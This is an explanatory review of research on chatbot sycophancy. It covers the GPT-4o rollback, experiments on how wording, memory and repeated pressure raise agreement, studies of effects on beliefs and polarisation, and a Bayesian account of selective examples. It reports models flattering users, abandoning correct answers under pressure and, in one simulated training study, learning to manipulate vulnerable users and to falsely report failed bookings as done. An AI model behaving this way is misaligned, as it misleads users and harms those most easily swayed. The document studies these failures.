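OpenAI finished releasing the GPT-4o update on Friday 25 April. On Sunday it changed the model's system prompt, the instructions a chatbot gets before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Its first public explanation, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

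The company then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat problems with a model's personality or reliability as grounds for stopping a release, even when its metrics are good. It also planned to let some volunteers try new versions early and to announce even subtle updates. It admitted that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that it had not made this use a primary focus.

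This is the company's own account, written within a week of the rollback, and it includes no data separating the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes. But it is a rare description of how such a failure happened in a product people were using. OpenAI trained one model on everyone's ratings, so people who had never rewarded flattery got it too, which complicates the idea that sycophancy gives each user what they want.

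### What the user's wording adds

A chatbot can only agree with a view that the user has revealed, however it was trained. A question can reveal a view without stating it. For example, a researcher asked ChatGPT about "the scene with the Hitler reference" in the film *Good Will Hunting*, which has no such scene, and ChatGPT confidently made one up. QOSHE's *You can persuade AI models to accept falsehoods as truth, study shows* (2026) includes his account of the exchange, which led his group to test five leading models on scenes that don't exist.

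It is hard to tell whether an answer like that is sycophantic or the model just doesn't know the film well enough. Shapira and colleagues count agreement as sycophantic only if the user's stance produced it. Testing this means comparing the answer with the one the model gives when the user has given no hint. A model might also be repeating whatever answer it has just read. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) therefore includes prompts that only mention one of the listed answers, as well as prompts in which the user believes it, an expert insists on it, or an expert hopes it is true.

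How much a chatbot agrees with a user depends partly on how the user words an opinion. *SWAY* (2026) describes controlled experiments in which models were substantially more sycophantic when users made statements than when they asked questions, and first-person wording increased the effect further. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) reports that Wang and colleagues also found more agreement with "I believe" than with a belief attributed to somebody else.

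The timing of a user's objection also matters. *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) summarises SycEval, which tested older versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on mathematics and medicine. The models deferred to the user in 58 per cent of all cases. The figure was 62 per cent when users put their objection in the opening message, higher than when they objected after getting an answer.

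SycEval's figures also include cases in which the user was right and the model corrected a wrong answer, so they aren't error rates. Simply telling the model that it was wrong produced the most of these corrections, while objections that cited a source produced the most changes from right to wrong. A model that changes its answer in response to a citation may be treating a bad source as good evidence, as a person might, rather than telling the user what they want to hear.

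### Memory and long conversations

Many chatbots now keep notes on their users or can read long stretches of earlier conversation. To study the effect, Jain and colleagues had 38 American college students use a chatbot built on GPT-4.1 Mini for two weeks instead of their usual one. The team then gave the students' conversation histories, which averaged 90 user messages each, to five models and asked them for advice on personal dilemmas. The dilemmas were adapted from an earlier test based on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Another language model judged whether each answer suggested that the user had done anything wrong.

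A memory profile, a short summary of what the system had learned about a person, raised agreement the most in three of the models. Compared with answers given without any history, agreement rose by 45 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 per cent for GPT-4.1 Mini. The profile made no significant difference to Llama 4 Scout, but the full conversations raised its agreement by 25 per cent. Neither significantly changed GPT-5.1's agreement, so a developer can evidently give a model a memory of its users without making it agree with them more.

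Some of the increase did not depend on the particular user. When the team gave the models artificial conversations instead of the participants' own, Llama 4 Scout still agreed 15 per cent more and Gemini 9 per cent more. A long conversation may make some models more agreeable regardless of its content.

The team also asked Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini to explain political topics with and without a participant's history, and participants rated how far each explanation reflected their own views. Here, unlike in the earlier results, the history made a difference only when the model could work out the person's politics, which GPT-4.1 Mini did for 71 per cent of participants and Claude for 45 per cent. In those cases, ratings were about a quarter to half a point higher on a four-point scale.

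A user therefore doesn't have to state an opinion for a chatbot to echo it. The students had revealed their politics over two weeks of ordinary questions, probably without meaning to. The study included only 38 people, all at American colleges, so the exact percentages could easily be different elsewhere. OpenAI was also more cautious, saying that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases but that there was no evidence of a broad increase.

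### Repeated pressure

In a paper for *Scientific Reports*, Jordan Rodriguez of the University of Arizona and colleagues tested how chatbots respond when users keep repeating a false claim. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes how the team wrote 100 false statements, such as "Cheese is green" and "Coffee stunts your growth", and repeated each one 50 times in a single conversation with each of seven models. Annotators who didn't know which model had written a response judged whether it affirmed the statement.

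GPT-3.5 affirmed false statements in 12.3 per cent of its responses and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 0.08 per cent (4 of 5,000). Gemini 1.5 Pro did so in 3.1 per cent, and the other four models in less than 1.5 per cent. Repetition made GPT-3.5 more likely to accept a false statement. It accepted 3 of the 100 statements the first time and 18 by the fiftieth. In some conversations it alternated between accepting and rejecting the same statement.

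Obscure statements made up 18 per cent of the set but 23.4 per cent of the affirmations. We would expect this if agreement grows most where the model is least certain, though the difference is modest. The annotators also counted a response as an affirmation if it rejected the statement but introduced another serious falsehood, so the rates include some errors other than agreement.

Arguing was less effective than repetition with most of the models. In a second experiment, the researchers sent 33 increasingly forceful messages, from mild disagreement to insults. According to Inc. Russia, the rate at which GPT-3.5 gave way fell to 2.6 per cent, while DeepSeek-R1's rose from 1 to 22.2 per cent. But DeepSeek often replied with sarcasm, and University of Arizona News' *Study* notes that the team could not reliably interpret those replies. It is therefore unclear how often DeepSeek gave way.

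Marvin Slepian, the senior author, told University of Arizona News that someone relying on a model that oscillates might make a critical decision "based simply on chance". The danger is real, but few people repeat one sentence 50 times, and companies have since replaced all seven models.

A more recent test suggests the problem persists. Researchers at University College London, working for UNESCO, challenged 15 models that had given correct answers about climate science. IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims* reports that every model eventually endorsed a false claim. Models answered straightforward questions correctly about 90 per cent of the time, but accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points when users kept disputing the answers. Eight out of ten switches to a wrong answer came at the first mild objection.

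This looks much worse than the Arizona results, but the two teams measured different things. Rodriguez and colleagues counted the share of all responses that affirmed a falsehood, so a model that gave in once in 50 repetitions would score 2 per cent. The same model would count as a failure in a headline figure based on whether a model ever gives in. The climate questions were also presumably harder than a question about the colour of cheese, and the users contradicted an answer the model had already given.

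Chatbots sometimes improve an answer by giving in to a challenge, so a fair test has to count changes for the better and for the worse. *Performance of the Large Language Models on the Chinese National Nurse Licensure Examination* (2025) counted both after challenging four systems' answers to 237 exam questions over three rounds.

| System | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Net loss |
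|---|---|---|---|
| Sider Fusion | 27 | 25 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 38 | 17 | 21 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 18 | 23 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 43 | 10 | 33 |

Gemini's accuracy fell the most but was still the highest at the end, at 72.6 per cent, just ahead of DeepSeek's. Gemini started with more right answers, so it had more to lose and fewer mistakes to correct. If challenges tend to make a system change its answer whether or not it was right, they will reduce accuracy most in the systems that were most accurate to begin with, and greater knowledge alone would not prevent sycophancy.

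### Which rewordings reduce agreement?

The experiments on wording suggest that someone who wants an independent opinion should ask a question instead of making a statement, and shouldn't reveal which answer they hope for. For example, "Is this business plan sound?" is better than "I think this business plan is sound." Presenting the view as someone else's should also help, since models agree less with beliefs stated in the third person.

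Some users have noticed that chatbots tend to agree with them. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, analysed 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum on ChatGPT. One person posed as somebody else to see whether the answer changed. Others compared several chatbots, tested ChatGPT with deliberately bad ideas, or told it to adopt a more critical persona. These are users' own reports, so they don't establish how well the methods work.

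Starting a new conversation can also help. Rodriguez and colleagues took responses in which a model had affirmed a falsehood and showed them to the same model without the earlier conversation. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini and DeepSeek corrected all of their errors, and according to Inc. Russia, Llama-3-70B corrected 96 per cent and GPT-3.5 only 32 per cent. Claude had made only four errors and corrected none of them.

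Another approach is to tell the model not to be swayed. *TRUTH DECAY* (2025) tested the instruction "Be skeptical of information that comes directly from the user", and *SyPS* (2026) asked models to make an independent judgment instead of following the user's perspective. But users are often right, so a model told to be sceptical might reject a valid correction, and *SycEval* shows that such corrections can be useful.

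All these precautions depend on the user wanting an independent answer. Noshin and colleagues found that people dealing with trauma, mental health problems or isolation often wanted ChatGPT to affirm them. Someone looking for confirmation has little reason to hide their opinion from a chatbot, and may reward it for agreeing.

### When a few users reward the wrong answer

Some users reward agreement that harms them, and a model that can recognise those users could, in principle, learn to give such agreement only to them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training. They repeatedly retrained it on conversations that had received especially good or bad ratings.

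Other language models played the users and supplied the ratings, so no real users took part. Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated the opening situations. In one setting, the chatbot acted as a therapist for people tempted by things like drugs, theft or violence. When all of the simulated users rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to encourage them within a few rounds of training.

In other settings, the model learned to tell users that a booking had gone through when the booking tool had failed without users seeing it. It also learned to agree strongly with whatever opinion it detected when users asked political questions, however extreme the opinion was.

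Not everyone would reward a therapist for encouraging harm, so the team divided the therapy users into two groups. Users in one group rewarded this, and their background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. Users in the other group seemed independent and gave sensible ratings. Even when the vulnerable group was only 2 per cent of users, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group and behaved normally with everyone else.

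The model got the best ratings by treating the groups differently, which it could do because it saw the background descriptions. A model that had to treat everyone alike would gain nothing by encouraging harm, since doing so would please two users in a hundred and displease the rest. The earlier formula shows how this can happen, although the team used a different training method. With β = 0.25, a bonus of 0.5 for agreeing with vulnerable users and an equal penalty for agreeing with others would take the same model from 40 per cent agreement to 83 per cent with vulnerable users and 8 per cent with the others.

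The results held when the descriptions no longer called anyone gullible, so the model could apparently use other consistent differences between the groups.

The team's safeguards were only partly effective. Adding safety training data did little, even when it made up three-quarters of the total. Having GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, though, the model stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and began to talk users out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

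Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity didn't reveal the problem either. When 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the retrained therapy model scored about the same as the original, because nothing in the tests would make it treat the user as vulnerable.

This behaviour fits the view that manipulation exploits a weakness, and it required neither great intelligence nor a cunning operator. It is less clear whether the model had intent, even in the thin sense that Carroll and colleagues proposed in their earlier work on manipulation. When the team had the model write out its reasoning before answering, it usually justified the harmful advice as good for the user, and quite often showed a willingness to deceive people for their own benefit. Williams and colleagues warn that such reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its answer.

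The experiment shows that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often it happens outside a simulation. Real people are less consistent than the simulated users, and their weaknesses are harder to detect. Each therapy conversation also consisted of a single exchange. The result wasn't limited to one small model, however, as the team found that larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, learned harmful behaviour in the same way.

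Evidence from real people covers only parts of the process. Wen and colleagues found that training on human evaluators' judgments could lead a model to mislead those evaluators about factual and coding questions. OpenAI used ratings from real users in the GPT-4o update, but it described a general shift towards agreement, not special treatment of vulnerable people. Jain and colleagues found that several models agree more when they have a profile of the user. A model would need such a profile to target anyone, but Jain and colleagues did not test whether vulnerable users got more agreement than others.

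## Does agreement from a chatbot change what people believe?

Agreement from a chatbot might make a person surer of a view she already holds, push her towards a more extreme version of it or lead her to act on it, but it can't convert her. Researchers can find one of these effects without the others. The result also depends on what the agreeable chatbot is compared with. If people who talked with it end up more confident than people who talked with a critical one, the first group may have gained confidence or the second may have lost it.

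### Political opinions

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compared agreeable and disagreeable chatbots in three experiments with 3,285 people. In the first, 1,083 Americans had a short discussion about gun control with GPT-4o. The researchers instructed one version of the model to validate the person's perspective and another to question it and suggest alternatives. A third version had no special instructions, and a control group talked with a chatbot about owning dogs and cats. People rated their support for gun control and their certainty before and after the conversation. The second experiment used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal health care, according to *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026).

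The agreeable chatbots made people's views more extreme and more certain. The disagreeable ones had the opposite effect, which fits the earlier evidence that chatbots can persuade people who disagree with them. People who had talked with an agreeable chatbot also rated themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) report in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* that the model with no special instructions, the version closest to what most people use, had no effect on political attitudes. The versions with special instructions only sometimes shifted them. The harm in these experiments therefore comes from chatbots that the researchers had made more agreeable than usual.

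People saw the agreeable chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. In the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, by contrast, people rated the chatbot as roughly neutral whichever side it took. Those participants were unsure what they believed, so neither side was clearly theirs. People seem to notice a slant mainly when it goes against them, so their own sense of bias is poor protection against a chatbot that flatters them.

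The third experiment separated the effects of one-sided facts and validation, which agreeable chatbots usually provide together. Some chatbots gave facts supporting only one side of the topic, while others only validated or disagreed. The one-sided facts were mainly responsible for the changes in extremity and certainty, and validation for how much people enjoyed the conversation. So the effect on beliefs looks much like ordinary persuasion by information, except that the information supports what the person already thinks.

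In a smaller study with a newer model, *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), 200 Americans discussed three proposals with GPT-5.4-mini: stronger moderation of social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. The model was given either no special instructions or instructions to be objective, mildly sycophantic or very sycophantic. People changed their ratings in about 37 per cent of discussions, with no reliable difference between the four versions.

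Their confidence, however, fell in 13.9 per cent of discussions with the objective chatbot and 3.6 per cent of those with the uninstructed one, with the sycophantic versions in between. These figures are uncertain because each version had about 50 people, and there was no comparison group that skipped the conversation. But the difference apparently came from the objective chatbot making some people less confident, rather than from flattery making people more confident.

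### Who was right in the quarrel?

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied how chatbots answer questions with few facts to look up, such as whether the user behaved badly towards a friend. They counted an answer as sycophantic if it endorsed what the user had done or planned to do. They found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than humans did.

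That figure draws on three sets of messages. On general advice questions, humans endorsed the person's action 39 per cent of the time, and the models' rate was 48 per cent higher. On posts from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51 per cent of the time. They also endorsed 47 per cent of the harmful or dishonest actions in the third set, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document. The headline figure is close to the average of 48, 51 and 47, so it is probably a gap in percentage points.

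The rates for the advice questions and the harmful actions leave out answers that didn't clearly take a side. The typical model took a clear side on only 885 of the 3,027 advice questions, and that side was usually the user's. It may therefore be less one-sided than the headline rates suggest.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or disapproved of it. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it over eight rounds with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of their behaviour. Everyone then answered questions on scales from 1 to 7. The table gives the difference between people who received endorsement and people who received disapproval.

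| | Imagined quarrel, experiment 1 | Imagined quarrel, experiment 2 | Own quarrel, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

Repair included apologising or changing one's own behaviour. Participants also wrote to the other person, and 75 per cent of those the chatbot had disapproved of apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those it had endorsed. Sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or discuss their point of view, which may partly explain the difference.

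The effects hardly depended on presentation. A warm, human-sounding reply changed people's judgments no more than a neutral, machine-like one with the same content. People trusted a reply less when they thought an AI had written it, but the reply influenced them just as much. The effects were stronger among people who saw the adviser as objective, and participants often called the sycophantic models "fair" or "honest".

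The main weakness is that the experiments compared endorsement only with disapproval. In the live chats, people were asked who was right only after the conversation, and their answers averaged roughly 5.2 with the endorsing chatbot and 4.2 with the disapproving one. The endorsing chatbot may have raised their confidence, the disapproving one may have lowered it, or both may have happened. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral chatbot because they had found that people often took neutral replies as quiet approval.

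*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* included a neutral chatbot, which presented several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. In one experiment, 1,099 people considered a conflict with the help of a sycophantic or neutral chatbot. Those with the sycophantic chatbot didn't blame the other person more than those with the neutral one, and were no worse at taking that person's perspective. In another experiment, 1,364 people either discussed personal matters with a chatbot every other day for three weeks or were in a group without one. The sycophantic chatbot left people more certain of their views than a chatbot that challenged them, but not significantly more certain than the neutral one. It also didn't significantly raise how people rated themselves relative to the average person, unlike the sycophantic chatbots in the experiments by Rathje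 and colleagues.

One possible explanation is that most of the effect in the *Science* paper came from disapproval, which made people reconsider. Another is that people take a neutral answer as approval, so the sycophantic chatbot had little to add. The second would be more worrying, because a chatbot could then make people surer they were right in a quarrel without telling them so. To tell which is correct, researchers would need to ask people before the conversation how right they felt, and include a group that talked to nobody.

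Sycophancy may have affected what people intended to do even though it didn't make them more certain. In the three-week study, people who used the sycophantic chatbot reported stronger intentions to act on its advice than people who used the neutral one. If the advice mostly endorsed their own plans, they had become more willing to carry out those plans, although the study didn't measure whether they followed through.

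### Advice that brought people closer together

Conlon and Schwardmann compared ordinary chatbot advice with no conversation, and their results point the other way. They gave 1,510 American adults ten decisions each from a set of 30 that other researchers had assembled. These included how much of three dollars to send to a stranger, how to divide money between a savings account and an investment fund, how much tax somebody owed, and whether to support a policy that would raise household incomes but cause 10 per cent inflation. Many involved real money.

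After reading about a decision, people said which way they were leaning. For about a third of the decisions, they then chose without talking to a chatbot. For the rest, they first talked with GPT-4o or GPT-5.2 for up to four minutes. Their first message, which they could edit, told the chatbot which way they were leaning. In half of these conversations, the chatbot was also instructed to help them feel confident about that leaning.

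To check whether the chatbot was sycophantic, the researchers listed 201 considerations that might favour one choice or another and had a language model mark which ones came up. Even without the extra instruction, the chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise a consideration when it supported the person's leaning than when it opposed it. Supporting considerations made up 62 per cent of the average conversation. The extra instruction raised this to 77 per cent.

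Each decision has a high option and a low option, such as sending a lot of money or a little. Conlon and Schwardmann measured polarisation as the gap between the average choices of people leaning towards each option. They then calculated how the chatbot changed the gap, in standard deviations:

change in polarisation = (effect on people leaning high) − (effect on people leaning low)

With the ordinary chatbot, which was mildly sycophantic, the two groups moved towards each other, and the gap between them changed by −0.113 − 0.103 = −0.216 standard deviations. Without a conversation the gap was 1.03 standard deviations, so talking with the chatbot closed about a fifth of it.

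With the more sycophantic chatbot, the change was only −0.033, which could easily be chance. Sycophancy therefore did affect people, since increasing it removed the moderating effect, but it didn't drive their choices further apart than if they had decided alone.

Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 experts in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, and 82 per cent expected a sycophantic chatbot to increase polarisation in these decisions. Instead, the estimated gap shrank in 25 of the 30 decisions, though the drop was statistically reliable in only ten, even by a lenient standard. The only decision with some evidence of a wider gap was how much to pay for two bags of coffee. Moral decisions and decisions with a correct answer gave similar results to the others.

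### How can a sycophantic chatbot change someone's mind?

Conlon and Schwardmann's main explanation is that people learn things from the chatbot that they had overlooked. Someone who leans towards a choice has probably thought of more reasons for it than against it, so the reasons against it are more likely to be new to them.

A chatbot can favour someone's view and still weaken it. Suppose a woman has four reasons for sending a lot of money and none for keeping it. The chatbot gives five reasons for sending it, including her four, and three against. Most of its reasons support her choice, but she has learned only one new reason for it and three against. A more sycophantic chatbot might give six reasons for and two against, so she would learn two new reasons on each side and have no reason to change her mind. These numbers are invented, but the shares of supporting reasons are close to the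 real ones.

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest two other reasons why information might outweigh agreement. A little flattery may make people more willing to listen to an objection. People may also have learned to discount a chatbot's praise, as employers discount a glowing reference.

There is some direct evidence that people learned something, since their errors on decisions with a correct answer were 0.12 standard deviations smaller after they talked with the ordinary chatbot. They also became more certain that they had chosen well, both on those decisions and on matters of preference, but not more confident that their initial leaning had been right. These are two kinds of certainty, and a rise in the first is harmless if the answer has improved too.

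That may not hold for the more sycophantic chatbot. It increased people's certainty more than the ordinary chatbot did but reduced their errors less, although the difference in errors wasn't always reliable. This is a small version of the overconfidence Rathje and colleagues found.

Other explanations fit the data less well. More flattery moved people less far from their leaning, but it should have moved them further if they were rebelling against obvious flattery. What the chatbot told them also mattered, which it wouldn't have if they had only needed time to think. And their answers became more accurate, which wouldn't have happened if the conversations had only made their choices more random.

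The share of supporting arguments also predicted the chatbot's effect on polarisation better than how agreeable or flattering it sounded. This matches the third experiment by Rathje and colleagues, where one-sided facts changed opinions and validation made the conversation pleasant. Cheng and colleagues similarly found that a warm tone made no difference to people's judgments. People's beliefs after a conversation seem to depend mainly on the reasons and verdicts the chatbot gives them, rather than on its tone.

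The biggest doubt about Conlon and Schwardmann's result is how far it extends to beliefs people care about. Their participants had usually formed a leaning only minutes earlier, on matters such as how to divide training hours between two horses. People have much more invested in their views on abortion or their own marriages. Conlon and Schwardmann reply that experts expected polarisation in these same decisions. That makes the result surprising, but it doesn't show that the result would hold for political beliefs. On political topics, the standard models in the experiments by Rathje and colleagues apparently didn't shift people's views in either direction.

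But agreement can also strengthen beliefs people aren't attached to. Conlon and Schwardmann cite *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) as evidence that using AI may increase confirmation bias in Wason's number task, where few people care what the rule is.

### The pull of a default slant

People may also move closer together because they have all talked to the same model. Suppose a chatbot leans towards some position, and everyone who talks with it moves a fixed fraction of the way there:

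change in view = fraction × (model's position − initial view)

Suppose two people start at 80 and 20 on a 100-point scale, and each moves one-fifth of the way towards the model's position. If that position is 50, they end up at 74 and 26. If it is 30, they end up at 70 and 22. The gap shrinks from 60 points to 48 in both cases, but in the second the average also falls from 50 to 46. A chatbot that reduces polarisation may therefore be drawing people towards its own side rather than towards the political centre.

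The feminism experiment looks more like the second case. When no stance was assigned, people shifted an average of 0.37 points towards "not far enough", and those who started closer to "too far" shifted more, by about 0.12 points for each point of difference. In the formula, the fraction is therefore 0.12, and the model's position is about three points nearer to "not far enough" than the average participant's. This is a rough calculation from one topic, but it suggests that the chatbot reduced disagreement mainly by bringing its opponents closer to its own position.

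Conlon and Schwardmann's participants moved by almost equal amounts from both sides, as if the model's position were in the middle. But that is an average over 30 unrelated decisions, so a slant towards the high option in one decision would cancel out a slant towards the low option in another. On questions with a correct answer, moving everyone towards the model's position also improves their answers if the model is right.

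Frantzi and colleagues cite other evidence of such a pull. In some experiments, people's opinions shifted after they used models with a partisan bias, and in others, biased writing assistants changed people's attitudes without their noticing.

The slant may also affect how well a model argues when someone gives it a side. When GPT-4o was told to argue that feminism had not gone far enough, it introduced new evidence in 98 per cent of conversations. When it was told to argue that feminism had gone too far, it did so in 88 per cent, and it changed the subject and hedged more often. With users who disagreed, it responded to their stated reasons 83 per cent of the time when arguing for "not far enough" but only 24.5 per cent of the time when arguing for "too far". People still found it about equally persuasive on both sides, so they apparently judged poorly how well it had argued and how much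 it had changed their views.

### Flattery and influence in the same conversation

The uninstructed version of GPT-4o in that experiment was also the most sycophantic. Frantzi and colleagues used another language model to code the transcripts, and it classified 98 per cent of this version's conversations as sycophantic, compared with 87 per cent when GPT-4o was assigned a stance. In nearly all the conversations, the chatbot enthusiastically validated people and reframed what they had said.

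Opinions shifted towards one side, and the shift was largest among people who disagreed with that side. This is evidence against sycophancy as the main influence, and it is stronger evidence than the finding Frantzi and colleagues emphasise, that sycophancy was not associated with opinion change.

The finding they emphasise is weak because only about 40 of the 452 conversations were not sycophantic, which leaves little to compare. The estimated effect of sycophancy on opinion was −0.05 points, with a margin of error of about half a point, so the true effect could have been as large as the whole shift that the uninstructed chatbot produced.

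Frantzi and colleagues also tested whether sycophancy pushed people towards the side they had started on. The estimate was slightly in the opposite direction, but too uncertain to draw much from. They observed sycophancy rather than assigning it at random, so the few conversations without it may have differed in other ways, such as users saying things that were harder to agree with.

People in sycophantic conversations felt that the chatbot shared more of their views, came away in a better mood and found it more persuasive. These associations have the same limits, but they fit the experiments in which researchers assigned people to receive validation, which they enjoyed.

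### Do people want a chatbot that agrees with them?

In most of these studies, people preferred agreement to criticism. Rathje and colleagues found that participants consistently chose sycophantic chatbots over disagreeable ones. Cheng and colleagues found that participants who received endorsement from a chatbot trusted it more than those who received disapproval, and were 13 per cent more willing to return to it for similar questions.

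Both of those comparisons were with a chatbot that disagreed with the user, so they don't show that people prefer agreement to neutrality. Another experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* tested that. In it, 500 people had short conversations with an agreeing, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, without labels, and chose one to continue with. The agreeing one was chosen by 54.6 per cent. They tended to say that it had understood them best and was the easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging one more often praised its objectivity. Many of the people who chose the agreeing chatbot were therefore looking for something other than a correct answer.

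The attraction lasted through the three weeks of the longer experiment. People who used the sycophantic chatbot felt increasingly understood by it, and by the end they were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as they were to ask close friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real-life social interactions than people who used the neutral chatbot (an average of 5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent no less time with others.

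But people don't seem to want more and more agreement. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, and were somewhat less willing to use it again. Naveed and Fain's participants rated the objective chatbot lower than the other three for respect and satisfaction, but they rated neither sycophantic version higher than the uninstructed one.

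In separate tests, the uninstructed model already sided with a user's stated view 72 to 80 per cent of the time, whereas an even-handed model would do so about 50 per cent of the time. People may dislike being contradicted but gain little from a chatbot that agrees more than an ordinary one does. They may also want different things at different times, since reassurance is more useful to someone describing a painful quarrel than to someone working out a tax bill.

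If users rewarded every increase in sycophancy, competition would push companies to build steadily more sycophantic chatbots. Conlon and Schwardmann sent their 60 standard opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies and found no clear trend towards more sycophancy in newer ones. On average, these models were about as sycophantic as the ordinary chatbot in their experiment. But users' preferences don't favour accuracy much either. In Naveed and Fain's tests, after repeated pressure from a user who was wrong, the objective version still had the right answer 82 per cent of the time, compared with only 60 per cent for the uninstructed version. The tests and the ratings came from different tasks, so nobody knowingly chose the less accurate chatbot, but companies that follow ratings may still end up building a less accurate one.

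People also don't seem to seek out AI advice where it would do the most harm. When Conlon and Schwardmann asked participants which decisions they would rather discuss with a chatbot, the participants showed no preference for those where the chatbot was more polarising. Those who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leanings than others did. These results are reassuring about economic decisions, but people may choose advisers differently in personal disputes, such as when they are angry with a sister.

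### Why the experiments disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from comparing different things.

| Source and chatbot | Compared with | What the chatbot supplied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rathje and colleagues, told to agree | Its effect measured before and after a political discussion | Validation, one-sided facts or both | Views more extreme and more certain |
| Cheng and colleagues, endorsing | A disapproving chatbot | A verdict on the user's conduct | People surer they were right, less willing to make amends |
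| *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, told to agree | A neutral chatbot | Support for the user's views and reasoning | No reliable difference in certainty |
| Conlon and Schwardmann, ordinary | No conversation | Considerations on both sides, 62 per cent supportive | Choices closer together |
| Conlon and Schwardmann, more sycophantic | No conversation | Considerations on both sides, 77 per cent supportive | No reliable change in polarisation |
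| Frantzi and colleagues, no assigned stance | Recording one's own views | Validation, with new evidence in 73 per cent of conversations | Opinions closer to the model's side |

The clearest evidence that agreement strengthens beliefs comes from studies in which researchers told chatbots to agree with users. Ordinary chatbots are sycophantic too, but they usually include some information that the user didn't ask for and may not welcome. Whether they strengthen or weaken a view seems to depend on how much of that information reaches the user. The risk should therefore be greater when a user asks only for supporting arguments, or when a company's training makes a model leave out opposing ones.

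Asking a sycophantic chatbot about a personal conflict may be more dangerous than asking it about a tax calculation. A chatbot has information about taxes that the user lacks, so it can correct her even while praising her reasoning. Its only information about a quarrel is what she has told it. It would help her most by suggesting how the other person might see the matter, but the sycophantic replies in Cheng and colleagues' experiments tended to leave that out. The user then gets only a verdict based on her own account.

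## Can selective agreement mislead someone who reasons well?

People who talk with an agreeable chatbot may already want to hear that they are right, so experiments on real users can't easily show whether the harm depends on that wish. Two papers from February 2026 avoid this problem by modelling a user who has no preferred answer and changes her mind exactly as much as the evidence seems to warrant.

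Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, gives the size of that change. Evidence multiplies the odds of an idea by how much more likely the evidence is if the idea is true than if it is false:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the idea is true ÷ chance of it if the idea is false)

Suppose you think there is a 20 per cent chance that your neighbour is away, which is odds of 1 to 4. Her windows stay dark all evening, which always happens when she is away and happens one evening in four when she is at home. Dark windows are therefore four times as likely if she is away, so the odds rise to 1 to 1, and you should now think there is a 50 per cent chance that she is away. If her windows were dark every evening, whether or not she was at home, seeing them dark would give you no reason to change your estimate.

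### Examples drawn from the user's own guess

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Rafael Batista and Thomas Griffiths treat sycophancy as a sampling problem. A user tells a chatbot her guess about how something works, hoping for more evidence. A sycophantic chatbot picks examples that fit the guess, but she assumes they come from the world at large.

A version of Wason's number task with only two possible rules shows how this affects her beliefs. The narrow rule allows 20 number triples. The broad rule, which is the true one, allows 200, including those 20. The user thinks the narrow rule is only 10 per cent likely, but she suggests it to the chatbot, which replies with a triple that fits it. If she assumes the triple was drawn at random from those the correct rule allows, its probability is 1 in 20 under the narrow rule and 1 in 200 under the broad one. The triple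 therefore makes her odds for the narrow rule ten times as high, and so does each further example of the same kind.

| Examples seen | Odds of the narrow rule | Her belief in it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| 1 | 10 to 9 | 53% |
| 2 | 100 to 9 | 92% |
| 3 | 1,000 to 9 | 99% |

A triple drawn from the true rule would have had a 90 per cent chance of breaking the narrow rule and refuting it immediately.

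The user's arithmetic is correct, but she is mistaken about where the examples come from. If she knew that the chatbot always chose examples that fit her guess, she would realise that the triple had a 1 in 20 chance of appearing whichever rule was true, and would keep her estimate at 10 per cent. Wason's volunteers, by contrast, knew that they had chosen the examples themselves.

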